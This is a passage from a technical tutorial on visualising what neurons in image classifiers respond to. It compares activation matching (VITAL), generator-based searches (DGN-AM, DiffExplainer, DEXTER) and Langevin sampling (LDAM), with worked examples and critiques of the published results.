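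Matching activations alone would also copy irrelevant background, such as grass if it appears in all of a beak detector's top photographs. For internal neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target neuron before matching. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target's activation backwards through the network and divides it among the earlier neurons that contributed to it. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a picture for a class and 2 to 3 minutes for an internal neuron, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

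The main evaluation covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and five networks, with three pictures per class. It measures how often the network under study assigns a picture to the right class, and how often CLIP does so using text descriptions of the classes. It also reports FID, a distance between the statistics of synthetic pictures and photographs, where lower is better. DeepInversion, one of the methods compared, also uses activation statistics but works only for output neurons. These are the results for ResNet-50:

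| Pictures | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| Fourier parameterisation | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| Real photographs | — | 69.1% | — |

Across the five networks, CLIP recognised 56% to 68% of VITAL's pictures and 4% to 18% of MACO's. The low MACO scores are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures they made for a related ResNet. Fel and colleagues used larger images than the 224-pixel ones used for the table, but when Görgün and colleagues tried 1,024 pixels, ResNet-50 recognised only 2.1%. MACO's scores evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

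VITAL also did better in two user studies. In the first, 58 people rated how well class pictures matched a word and how well pictures of internal neurons matched their reference images, then described class pictures in their own words. VITAL's pictures received many more high ratings, and participants' descriptions of them were closer to the true class. In the second, 42 people predicted which of two partly covered images would activate a neuron more strongly. For internal neurons, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier pictures, but these differences are modest and based on only nine neurons.

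The prediction task is the better test for diagnosis. VITAL optimises its pictures to resemble the reference photographs in the network's internal activations, so high ratings for resemblance to those photographs are unsurprising. A picture built from photographs of a class may also be easy to recognise even if the output neuron ignores much of what it shows. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance weighting to the picture for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the result emphasised the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe a trade-off between how easily people understand a picture and how faithfully it reflects the network's reasoning. The weighted version is preferable for debugging.

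VITAL uses its set of reference images as its image prior. As the researchers added more images from other classes to the set for ResNet-50, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 67% to 47%, while ResNet-50's own rate stayed above 99%. The network's own recognition rate therefore can't be used to detect a badly chosen set. We also shouldn't expect VITAL to show a pattern that the reference images lack.

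### Looking for variety

The easiest way to look for several modes is to start from different noise. Nguyen and colleagues recount that Erhan and colleagues usually got the same picture each time. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts human brain activity, using five starts for each of seven brain regions. The details varied, but each region kept its general type of pattern, such as facial features for a region that responds to faces. They also replaced one of the five face pictures in their published grid with the clearest face they had produced, so the grid may exaggerate how reliably faces appear.

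To push several pictures apart, *Feature Visualization* computes for each one a table G of how strongly channels are active at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(position) · aⱼ(position), summed over all positions

The penalty is the cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of pictures. For one GoogLeNet neuron, a single picture suggested that it responds to the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, which suggested that it responds to fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. But the penalty can also create differences unrelated to the neuron, including stray eyes, so we should measure separately how strongly each picture activates it.

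Multifaceted visualisation uses more carefully chosen starting images. To visualise an internal neuron in CaffeNet, Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 of 50,000 images that activated it most. They described each image by the activations in the neuron's layer, reduced these to two dimensions and divided the images into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started activation maximisation from each average.

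This worked well for output neurons, giving separate pictures of produce and of the shop front for the "grocery store" neuron. Internal neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different modes, but the differences grew from the third layer onwards. The method often failed in the two fully connected layers before the output, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. One neuron gave something like a turtle with goggles even when the starting average came from human faces or cars. The researchers could not tell whether the neuron combined several concepts or responded to curved outlines.

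When optimisation starts from an average of photographs, the average's colours and general layout often survive, so these features of the result may come from the photographs rather than the neuron. A useful control is to start from the same average and maximise an unrelated neuron. Anything that appears in both results is unlikely to be specific to the first neuron.

VITAL can separate modes by clustering the reference patches and making one picture per cluster. For one ResNet-50 channel, the pictures showed a burrito and a dog's body, and for another they showed a mattress and a racing car. In both methods, a person still chooses the number of clusters.

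### Signs of failure and what to do about them

If every random start produces the same picture, the neuron may have only one mode, or nearly every search may be reaching the same one of several modes. We can check by grouping the natural images that activate the neuron, including those that activate it moderately. If there are several groups, we can start searches from each group's average or use each group as a separate reference set. If every run still produces the same picture, the next step is a sampling-based method, because more random starts are unlikely to help.

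An optimised image may activate its target far more than any natural image does, and it may contain patterns that never occur in real images. Bladon and Bent found that their optimised face picture raised the predicted activity to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. However, they compared it with only one ordinary photograph, and the target was a modelled brain region. Ju and colleagues' pictures of internal neurons are closer to our case, and they exceeded the best photographs by a much smaller margin. Restricting the search can help. Bladon and Bent's colour pictures had a layer of fine texture that disappeared in greyscale, while the activation barely changed (0.343 against 0.339). We can also stop the search when the activation reaches the level of the best photographs. Even then, we need a separate test of whether the network processes the picture as it would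 a photograph.

Optimisation does not always produce a picture that activates the neuron strongly. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic pictures for 90 internal neurons of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. A MACO picture activated the neuron more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs only 26% of the time, a Fourier picture 31% and a VITAL picture 56%. If a picture's activation falls well below that of the top photographs, the constraints may be too tight or the search may have stalled. In that case, one can try more steps, gentler transformations or a different start before interpreting the picture.

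When a visualisation shows texture without an object, the neuron may really detect texture, or the method may have filled the frame with fragments. Comparing the neuron's activations on patches of the texture cropped from photographs with those on the whole object can help tell which. If the patches activate the neuron just as strongly, the visualisation is probably right. If the whole object activates it much more strongly, the neuron can be maximised at one position instead of averaged over the channel, or the search can be biased towards the centre. VITAL can also reduce repetition, but a learned image generator is a better choice if the arrangement of the parts is missing.

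## GAN-based methods: searching the codes of an image generator

Pixel optimisation often fails to arrange parts into a whole object because it adjusts every pixel separately. A trained image generator produces all the pixels from one latent code, so changing one number in the code can reshape or recolour a whole object. DGN-AM, from 2016, is the best-known early method that searches these codes.

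### How DGN-AM trains the generator and searches for a code

Nguyen and colleagues used a generator that two of them had already trained to run part of CaffeNet in reverse. The training involves four networks:

- The encoder is CaffeNet up to its sixth layer, called fc6. It turns a photograph into a code of 4,096 activations, and its weights stay fixed.
- The generator turns the code back into a picture.
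- The comparator is CaffeNet up to its last pooling layer. It provides activations for comparing the picture with the photograph.
- The discriminator does the same job as in any GAN.

The generator learns to match the photograph's pixels, to match the activations the photograph produces in the comparator, and to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs. Matching pixels alone would give blurred pictures, because where the code does not determine a detail, the average of the possible details has the smallest expected squared error.

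After training, the generator's weights stay fixed and the search changes only the code:

1. Start from a random code h and generate the picture G(h).
2. Run the picture through the network under study and record the neuron's activation, f(G(h)).
3. Backpropagate from the neuron to the pixels, then through the generator to the code.
4. Move the code a small step along this gradient and shrink it slightly.
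5. Reset any number in the code that has left its allowed range, and repeat from the new picture.

A penalty on the length of the code shrinks it, so the search maximises f(G(h)) − 0.005‖h‖. To set the allowed ranges, the researchers ran validation photographs through the encoder and measured the standard deviation σ of each of the 4,096 numbers. Each number has to stay between 0 and 3σ. The lower limit is zero because fc6 never outputs negative values. These limits improved the pictures substantially, presumably because they keep the search near codes that the generator was trained on.

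The researchers also tried generators trained on codes from the third, fifth and seventh layers, but the fc6 codes gave the best pictures. Codes from the third and fifth layers, which are convolutional, produced repeated fragments. Each number in such a code represents only a small area, so the code doesn't determine how many robins the picture should contain.

The researchers chose the "best" penalty weight, step size and number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that produced the best-looking pictures. They also found no correlation between how recognisable a DGN-AM picture was and how strongly it activated its neuron, so a better-looking picture is no more likely to be a strong stimulus.

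### What the generator contributes

The gradient that reaches the code is

gradient for the code = Jᵀg

where g is the gradient for the pixels and J is a table of how much each pixel value changes when each number in the code rises. Suppose that raising one number in the code by 1 brightens a bird's beak by 1 and its wings by 1. If a neuron has a weight of 1 on the beak and 0 on the wings, the gradient for this number is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. The search raises it, and wings appear in the picture although they add nothing to the activation.

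Suppose the neuron also has a weight of 5 on a watermark that no number in the code can change. The watermark adds 5 × 0 = 0 to the gradient, so it never appears in the image, even though the neuron responds to it more strongly than to the beak. In a real generator J changes as the code changes, but the same calculation applies at every step. A generator can therefore fill in the rest of an object when the neuron responds to only part of it, but it can't produce a pattern it has never learned.

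A generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may add grass to a picture made for the "lawn mower" neuron, whether or not the neuron responds to grass. This weakens one of the arguments for synthetic images, in which Nguyen and colleagues reason that grass in such a picture makes us more confident that the neuron responds to it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the generator determines the resulting pictures. They trained three CaffeNets, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. To make the copies, they shuffled the quarters of each photograph for one network, reordered the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes mostly looked normal.

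They also investigated why some pictures show a patch of fur instead of a whole dog. They took five classes with this problem and moved the photographs that showed the object in a standard view into new classes. Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed this view, compared with 31% for table lamps, which had given good pictures from the start. After retraining, the neuron for the new school bus class produced whole buses with wheels and windows. The earlier pictures probably showed fragments because the neuron had learned from varied photographs.

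These experiments show that the generator doesn't turn everything into a tidy photograph. However, they tested output neurons and very obvious alterations, so they don't show whether the generator would add wings to a picture made for an internal neuron that detects beaks.

### Other networks, internal layers and the Berkeley objection

DGN-AM's generator worked well for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, which has 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Its pictures were less sharp for a network that classifies human actions in videos. That network differed from CaffeNet in its architecture and its training images, so either could be the reason. Architecture alone seems to matter, because the pictures were also worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, even though both were trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that gradients may also travel less well through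 deeper networks. Studying a newer network will probably require training a new generator for it or using a more general one.

The video network shows how a visualisation can lead to a diagnosis. The synthetic videos jumped from frame to frame, which suggested that the network ignored the order of frames. The researchers then shuffled the frames of a real video and found that the network's decision barely changed.

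In a comparison across all eight layers of CaffeNet, DGN-AM and multifaceted visualisation often agreed on what an internal neuron detects, and DGN-AM gave more realistic colours and textures. But DGN-AM did badly on human and animal faces, with clear failures in the fourth, fifth and sixth layers.

DGN-AM also visualised neurons in the fifth layer of the scene network. Earlier researchers had labelled these neurons by sliding a patch over photographs, recording where it lowered the activation, and asking people to name the regions that mattered. DGN-AM's pictures suggested the same labels without photographs of scenes. For one neuron labelled as a detector of television screens, the pictures also showed people on television.

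Jiang and colleagues, the Berkeley group that developed LDAM, object that DGN-AM "is only accurate for high-level layers and fully-trained networks", but they report no experiment to support this. The agreement across CaffeNet's layers counts against the claim that it is accurate only for high-level layers, though the failures on faces show that some internal neurons are a problem. The generator is unnecessary in the first layer, because an L2-penalised image shows the filter itself.

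Nguyen and colleagues visualised a CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps. The pictures were blurry at first and became clearer over the first 200,000 steps as accuracy improved. Early pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against blue sea, and the trunks themselves appeared only at around 300,000 steps. They also trained two networks on a tenth and a quarter of ImageNet until both had memorised their training photographs. These networks scored only 20.2% and 31.5% on new photographs, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained network, but their pictures were still recognisable.

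The objection is therefore too broad, but these results don't show that the pictures are accurate either. The researchers judged all the pictures by eye. A blurry picture of a half-trained neuron could mean that the neuron has only learned something vague, or that the generator, which was built around a fully trained CaffeNet, can't produce the images that activate the neuron most.

DGN-AM's pictures also lack variety. Nguyen and colleagues observe in their 2019 survey that the pictures resemble the nine photographs that activate the neuron most. One way to find other kinds of picture that activate a neuron is to maximise it together with a second neuron, while penalising the difference between their activations. Combining the "prison" and "candles" neurons produced a picture of a prison at night. Because the second neuron also influences the picture, we need to measure how strongly the result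 activates the first. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* instead added noise to the search.

### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

Newer methods use a text-to-image diffusion model as the generator and search for a prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimised what is called a soft prompt. A text encoder normally converts each word of a prompt into a vector, and a soft prompt replaces one or more of these vectors with freely adjustable numbers. For an internal neuron, DiffExplainer maximises

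average of f(G(z, t)) over random noise z

where t is the soft prompt and G(z, t) is the picture that the diffusion model makes from it, starting from noise z. Each optimisation step uses new noise, because a prompt tuned to a single noise pattern may not work with others. A faster version of the diffusion model needs fewer than ten denoising steps, which makes it practical to backpropagate through all of them. The user can also fix part of the prompt, such as "a texture of", to look for the textures that matter most.

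Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer with DGN-AM on CaffeNet's output neurons. For "bee", DGN-AM produced images of bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers. DiffExplainer also produced dogs, snow and trees without a sled for "dog sled", and the American flag for "flagpole". Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM hides such biases because it can only generate images from the distribution its generator learned.

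The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator, however. DGN-AM's generator was trained on ImageNet, which contains many flowers, and the two methods also have different objectives. DGN-AM maximises the score before softmax, while DiffExplainer maximises the class probability. The flower picture suggests that flowers can be enough for CaffeNet to classify an image as "bee". Showing that the neuron responds more strongly to flowers than to bees would require comparing its activations on both pictures.

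The researchers also tried to detect misleading features automatically in a ResNet-50. They used Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people labelled the five most important features for each class as either core, meaning part of the object, or spurious. The features are neurons in the last internal layer. DiffExplainer generated ten pictures per feature, and a segmentation model measured how much of each picture the object filled. If the object filled little of the picture, the method classified the feature as spurious.

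For animals, this agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time in classes whose five features were all core or all spurious. In classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level for a two-way label. Pennisi and colleagues blame the quality of the human labels, but their objective for this task could also explain the drop, because it rewards a high class probability as well as the feature's activation. The class term alone could lead to the right answer in an unmixed class, but in a mixed class the method has to tell the features apart.

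Zhou and colleagues showed how much such an extra term can matter by generating pictures for one sparse autoencoder feature while also rewarding a match with a fixed text. As the text-match score rose from 4 to 41, the pictures changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Anyone visualising an internal neuron should leave the class out of the objective, or at least compare the pictures with and without it.

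### How DEXTER finds words

*DEXTER*, from the same laboratory as DiffExplainer, searches for ordinary words, so that a person can read the resulting prompt:

1. It starts with a sentence containing blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …".
2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, scores every entry in its vocabulary of 30,522 for each blank. A vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence influences these scores, and it is the only thing that DEXTER trains.
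3. A procedure called Gumbel-softmax picks one word for each blank, usually a high-scoring one, in a way that still lets gradients through.
4. Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into a picture in four denoising steps.
5. The network under study processes the picture. The loss is −f for an internal neuron and the negative log of the probability for a class, and its gradient travels all the way back to the vector.

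The gradient is very weak by the time it reaches the vector, so DEXTER keeps track of the word that has worked best on average in each blank. A second loss pushes BERT towards that word. In tests on 30 ImageNet classes, multi-word prompts found without the second loss activated the target class in 12 of every 100 pictures, compared with 75 for prompts found with it.

The developers compared these prompts with simpler ones. The top five features were all spurious for half of the classes and all core for the other half. The table shows the percentage of pictures that activated the target class.

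| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43 | 86 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

When the network relies on the object, typing the class name works almost as well as ten minutes of optimisation. DEXTER is more useful for classes where the network relies on something else. For a bird classifier with misleading backgrounds, for example, it found "woods" and "jungle" for landbirds and "sea" and "lake" for waterbirds. The figures for DiffExplainer probably understate its ability, because turning its soft prompts into captions loses information.

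DEXTER can also write a report on a class. One language model captions 50 of the pictures, and another looks for patterns in the captions. To check whether the reports were invented, the developers added the most prominent visual cue from each one to the prompt, and the activation rose. But reports can still raise false alarms. When the developers trained an age classifier on data with too many men in the youngest group, the report on that group listed possible biases in skin tone and facial features before it mentioned gender.

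### Why prompts suit classes better than internal neurons

Output classes have names, and diffusion models learn from captions that use those names. But an internal neuron may respond to a curve at a certain angle or a texture on the left of the picture, which captions rarely mention. A prompt also has to work with many noise patterns, and the noise largely determines the layout, so a prompt can't easily specify a position.

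Zhou and colleagues call this a prompt information bottleneck and express it mathematically. Their ideal distribution is the one from the first section, with Z added so that the probabilities sum to one:

q*(x) = n(x) · exp(βf(x)) / Z

They measure how far a distribution q departs from natural images n by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖n), which is the average of log(q(x)/n(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two are identical. Now let m be the average activation under q*, and let q be the distribution of pictures from some prompt. Substituting the formula for q* gives

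KL(q‖n) − KL(q*‖n) = KL(q‖q*) + β · (average activation under q − m)

If the prompt's pictures activate the neuron at least as strongly as those from q*, the last term can't be negative. The prompt's pictures must then depart further from natural images than those from q* do, by at least KL(q‖q*). If no prompt comes close to q*, this difference is large. Its size for any particular neuron can't be read from the equation and has to be measured by experiment.

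Zhou and colleagues compared DiffExplainer and MACO with their own method, which guides the diffusion model by a feature's gradient without a prompt. They tested 100 sparse autoencoder features from DINOv3, a 2025 general-purpose image network, and adjusted each method to reach similar activations. The average activation was 15.3 for DiffExplainer, 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for the new method. Four people who didn't know which method had made the pictures then rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. DiffExplainer averaged 1.95, MACO 1.92 and the new method 2.92. DiffExplainer's prompts could therefore activate the features, but the resulting pictures didn't clearly show a shared concept.

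Language may not be the only reason. Two of the illustrated features seem to respond to heart shapes and wings, which are easy to name, yet DiffExplainer's pictures of them were hard to interpret. Pennisi and colleagues report that their search is unstable and sometimes gets stuck, depending on the random seed, so a bad result may mean either that no good prompt exists or that the search didn't find one.

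Restricting the search to real words narrows the bottleneck. To visualise neurons in the last internal layer, DEXTER used a sentence with only one blank, so each search ended in a single word. In the DEXTER study, 100 participants compared the pictures with heatmaps of the regions that activated each neuron. They tended to prefer DEXTER for matching meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for matching shape, texture and colour. DiffExplainer's soft prompt is therefore the better choice for an internal neuron that detects a texture.

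### Checks that separate the neuron from the generator

The first check is to repeat the search with a generator trained on different images and see which parts of the picture remain. If one generator produces a beak on a whole bird and another produces a beak-like shape on a kettle, the neuron can probably be activated without the bird. Agreement between generators is weaker evidence, because two generators trained on natural photographs may share biases. Neither is likely to produce an unnatural pattern such as a fine grating, so an end-to-end method is a useful third comparison.

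We can also mask parts of the picture and measure the activation again. Suppose a generated picture of a bee on a flower gives an activation of 20 and a plain grey picture gives 2. The share of the response that depends on a region is

(activation of the full picture − activation with the region covered) / (activation of the full picture − activation of the grey picture)

If covering the bee lowers the activation to 18, its share is 2/18, or 11%. If covering the flower lowers it to 6, its share is 14/18, or 78%. Together, these results would mean that the bee is mostly the generator's addition. The edges of a mask can themselves affect the neuron, so it is worth repeating the measurement with blurred and photographic fillings. If the picture contains two flowers and either is enough to activate the neuron strongly, covering one will barely change the activation, so we should also cover both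 together.

If the generated picture's activation is far below the natural range, say 12 when the best photographs reach 25, the generator may be unable to produce the pattern that most activates the neuron. One can test this directly with an encoder-based generator such as DGN-AM's by encoding one of the best photographs, reconstructing it and measuring the activation again. If the activation falls from 25 to 8, the code or the generator has lost something that activates the neuron. If it stays near 25, the generator can produce the pattern, and the search is more likely to have caused the weak result.

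Finally, we should record the activations of the other neurons in the same layer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a picture optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, perhaps even more strongly, since the two antelopes look alike. To see what distinguishes one neuron from the others, we can maximise its softmax value across the layer instead of its raw activation. This matters when a network confuses two classes, because we can't tell from a picture that activates both neurons equally why the network predicted the wrong class.

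## Sampling in pixel space with Langevin dynamics

Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization (LDAM) works directly on pixels and produces a continuing series of images that excite a neuron. In contrast, a generator can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to make, and a pixel optimiser returns one image per run. Jiang and colleagues built LDAM in 2018 as an interactive tool that animates the images live while the user adjusts the settings. The method is easy to run, but it is much harder to know whether its images represent everything that excites the neuron.

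### The density and the update

LDAM aims to draw from the density that the first section gave for sampling in general:

P(x) ∝ exp((f(x) + λR(x)) / T)

Jiang and colleagues derive the distribution to sample from by multiplying a factor for the activation, exp(f(x)/T), by a factor for how natural the image looks, exp(λR(x)/T). They assume that the two are independent. This assumption is doubtful for a trained network because its neurons respond to patterns common in natural images, but the product still defines what to sample.

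Langevin dynamics never has to calculate P(x) itself. It needs only the gradient of the total, f(x) + λR(x), at the current image:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Calculate the gradients of f and R.
3. Add together ∇f, λ∇R and a fresh random number η for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
4. Multiply the result by the step size β and add it to the image.
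5. Repeat from step 2. After a warm-up period, keep each new image as a sample.

In symbols,

new x = x + β(∇f(x) + λ∇R(x) + η)

The noise keeps the image from settling at a nearby peak, as in the general step from the first section. The series of images is called a chain, and the burn-in is the early period when the images still depend heavily on the random start. LDAM treats the burn-in as over once the activation has passed a chosen threshold and become stable.

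Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced this kind of sampler for the weights of a model. They estimated each gradient from a small batch of data and shrank the steps towards zero so that the errors would average out. In LDAM, f(x) doesn't depend on a batch of data, so the gradients have no such error and a small fixed step is enough. Their rule of ending the burn-in once the added noise outweighs the batch error doesn't apply to LDAM either, because without batch error this condition is met from the first step.

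### A linear neuron, worked through

For a linear neuron f(x) = w · x with the L2 penalty, we can calculate the distribution of the samples exactly. The exponent is (w · x − ½λ‖x‖²)/T, and completing the square turns it into

−(λ/2T)‖x − w/λ‖² + a constant

This is the exponent of a normal distribution. The pixel values are independent, their means are the entries of w/λ, and each has variance T/λ.

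For an image of two pixels with w = (2, −1), λ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, the mean is (4, −2) and each pixel has a variance of 0.2, so its standard deviation is 0.447. The activation has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 200 independent samples leaves an error of about 0.447/√200, or 0.032, in each pixel.

Successive samples from a chain, however, are not independent. With β = 0.1, each step removes only 5% of the image's distance from the mean before adding noise, so neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.95. Averaging 200 successive samples is therefore only about as accurate as averaging six independent ones, with an error of about 0.19. Burn-in is slow for the same reason. A chain that starts from grey takes about 90 steps before its expected image is within 1% of w/λ.

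Jiang and colleagues point out that this case gives a simple test of the code. If we run LDAM on a first-layer neuron, using its value before the ReLU, the average should reproduce the neuron's filter.

For a linear neuron, sampling adds nothing to L2-penalised optimisation, because the average sample is the same as the optimised image and the spread depends only on T and λ. In a deep network, the spread also depends on how quickly the activation falls around a peak. If a change of size u in some direction lowers the activation by ½cu², the variance in that direction is roughly T/(λ + c). Raising c from 0 to 4.5 reduces the standard deviation from 0.447 to 0.141. Samples therefore vary most in the directions where changes lower the activation least, which a single optimised image cannot show.

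### Changing the step size changes the temperature

The temperature does not appear in LDAM's update, because β and σ determine it between them. To see how, compare the update with the standard form that Welling and Teh use:

new x = x + (ε/2)∇log P(x) + noise with variance ε

The gradient of log P is the gradient of the total divided by T. LDAM multiplies the gradient of the total by β and adds noise with variance β²σ². The two forms match if β = ε/(2T) and β²σ² = ε, which gives

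T = βσ²/2

In the two-pixel example, β = 0.1 and σ = 1.41 give T = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.01 for a smoother animation without changing σ reduces T to 0.01 and the standard deviation of the samples from 0.447 to 0.141. The neuron then looks more selective, although it has not changed. Keeping T at 0.1 would require raising σ to 4.47.

Jiang and colleagues describe the step size as a trade-off between local and global exploration, but give no formula linking it to σ. They also mention schedules in which β shrinks over time. If σ stays fixed, this lowers the temperature towards zero and gradually turns the sampler into an optimiser. Their full algorithm also uses momentum, adding a fraction γ of the previous move to each new one. For small steps, this divides the step size in the formula by 1 − γ, so γ = 0.9 makes the temperature ten times as high.

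Large steps cause a further error. For a linear neuron without momentum, the variance of the samples is 1/(1 − βλ/2) times the correct value, βσ²/(2λ). The variance is 2.6% too high at βλ = 0.05 and double the correct value at βλ = 1, and the chain never converges at βλ = 2 or more. The usual remedy is the Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each proposed image with a probability that cancels the error. Welling and Teh omit the test because the rejection rate approaches zero as the steps shrink. LDAM also omits it, so its steps need to be small.

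### The discriminator as an adjustable prior

Without any prior, LDAM's images for a digit classifier were noise, as are most images in pixel space. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) explored the whole input space of networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Ordinary samplers tend to get stuck in one part of it, so their sampler counted the output values it had already visited and steered towards the rarer ones. Even at output values typical of real digits, unrecognisable images far outnumbered recognisable ones. A sampler that uses the activation alone will therefore almost always return noise, even if it works well.

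The L2 penalty restrains the pixel values but leaves individual samples noisy. As a second prior, Jiang and colleagues use a GAN-style discriminator D, which scores images from 0 (generated) to 1 (real). They train it in rounds:

1. Run LDAM with the current discriminator until D rates the image above 0.9.
2. Make a batch in which half the images are generated and half are real.
3. Update the discriminator on this batch and start again.

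Each round trains the discriminator on artefacts that its previous version accepted. The artefacts change as the classifier learns, so the researchers repeat the training.

The user controls the weight on the discriminator. For the digit classifier, even a small weight removed much of the noise, and larger weights gave images that looked like handwriting. At the highest setting, the researchers ignored the classifier and sampled from the discriminator alone. Such samples are a useful control for any neuron, because a pattern that appears without the neuron's influence is poor evidence about it.

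A strong discriminator also tends to keep the chain within one kind of image, which Jiang and colleagues call mode-locking. They lower the discriminator's weight to let the chain explore and raise it again to get cleaner images.

In the formula, R is D itself. Since D never exceeds 1, a weight of 0.75 at T = 1 can make a realistic image at most e^0.75 ≈ 2.1 times as likely as noise with the same activation. That is far too little to offset the much larger number of noise images. The visible effect probably comes from another step in the algorithm, which rescales the neuron's and discriminator's gradients because they can differ greatly in size. After rescaling, the discriminator can strongly influence the image even where D is almost flat.

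Rescaling makes the control usable, but the resulting images generally no longer follow P(x), and T = βσ²/2 no longer gives their temperature. With the discriminator on, LDAM is better suited to finding candidate patterns than to estimating how common they are.

### The case studies

Jiang and colleagues tried LDAM on three collections of images, always visualising output neurons before the softmax.

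The first dataset was MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. They trained LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, for ten epochs (passes through the training images). It reached 98.7% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. Averaging the network's weights over the last five epochs (parameter averaging) raised accuracy to 99.11%, or about 41 fewer mistakes. Averaging the predictions of the saved networks instead gave 99.09%.

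They compared the two networks using the L2 penalty and averages of many samples. In these averaged images, a dark pixel means that brightening it would lower the score. For the digit 4, the ordinary network's image had one dark vertical stripe in the middle, while the parameter-averaged network's had many. They concluded that parameter averaging gives output neurons more modes, and suggested that this makes the network more robust.

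The second dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 32×32-pixel training photographs in ten classes. A VGG network scored 85.3% on its validation images. LDAM's averages looked clearer than pictures from ordinary activation maximisation with the same L2 penalty, and one run produced a varied set of boats. Adding the discriminator made ships and trucks easier to recognise. Parameter averaging again seemed to produce more modes, especially for birds, cats and dogs, but the discriminator weakened this effect.

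Some of the bird, deer and dog pictures also differed in overall colour, from warm to cool. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the network's insensitivity to colour temperature. However, these pictures came from different points during training, so changes in the network or the discriminator could also explain the colours. Tinting a few photographs and measuring the score would test this insensitivity more directly.

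For ImageNet, they trained an AlexNet and a ResNet and averaged the last 200 images of each chain, with a discriminator weight of 0.75 and an L2 weight of 0.1. For the airplane class, the ResNet's picture contained many small areas of response, while the AlexNet's areas were larger. As they raised the discriminator weight from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.25, the pictures for the ResNet's Shih-Tzu neuron changed from showing local detail to showing the overall structure of a dog.

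They judged all of these pictures by eye. *Exploratory model analysis for machine learning*, a Berkeley thesis, makes LDAM part of a larger interactive toolkit. It also includes user studies meant to show how people from different backgrounds benefit from the tools, but people can find a tool helpful even if its pictures are inaccurate.

### Does parameter averaging really create more modes?

The evidence for extra modes consists mainly of averages, which don't show how many modes there are. Many stripes in the picture for 4 could mean that the neuron responds strongly to several kinds of 4, each with one stripe in a different place, or to a single image with many stripes. Looking at the individual samples would distinguish the two.

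The scale of the scores is another possible explanation. If parameter averaging multiplies every score by s, then

(s·f(x) + λR(x)) / T = (f(x) + (λ/s)R(x)) / (T/s)

so sampling from the new network is equivalent to sampling from the old one with both T and λ divided by s. If the averaged network's scores were half as large, its samples would look more varied simply because the effective temperature had doubled. Rescaling the gradients removes some of this dependence, but it also changes the balance between the gradient and the noise. A fairer comparison would first scale the scores to have the same spread on real photographs, then repeat the experiment with several pairs of networks.

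The discriminator's effect is equally hard to interpret, because it may have locked the chain into one of several real modes or removed patterns that never occur in photographs. One test is to run the sampler without the discriminator, take a sample from each apparent mode, and start a new chain from each sample with the discriminator on. If the new chains remain different and still activate the neuron strongly, the first explanation is more likely.

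### How averaging can blend two modes into neither

Suppose a neuron detects an edge between two neighbouring pixels, whichever side is brighter, so that f(x) = 2|x₁ − x₂|. With the L2 penalty and λ = 0.5, the two best images are (4, −4) and (−4, 4), each with an activation of 16. If a chain spends equal time near both, its samples average to (0, 0), a flat grey image with an activation of zero.

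An unequal mixture is more misleading because its average looks like a sensible answer. If 150 of 200 samples come from the first mode and 50 from the second, the average is close to (2, −2). This looks like a fainter edge with the first side brighter, and gives no sign that the neuron also responds to the opposite edge.

Measuring the neuron's activation on the average image can reveal the problem. For a linear neuron, this activation would equal the mean of the samples' activations. Here, the samples' activations average about 16, while the average image has an activation of 8 in the unequal case. A large gap like this is a reason to group the samples by their activations in the neuron's layer and average each group separately. The gap does not prove that there are several modes, since averaging would also blur a single pattern that appears in different places.

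### Why a chain may never find every mode

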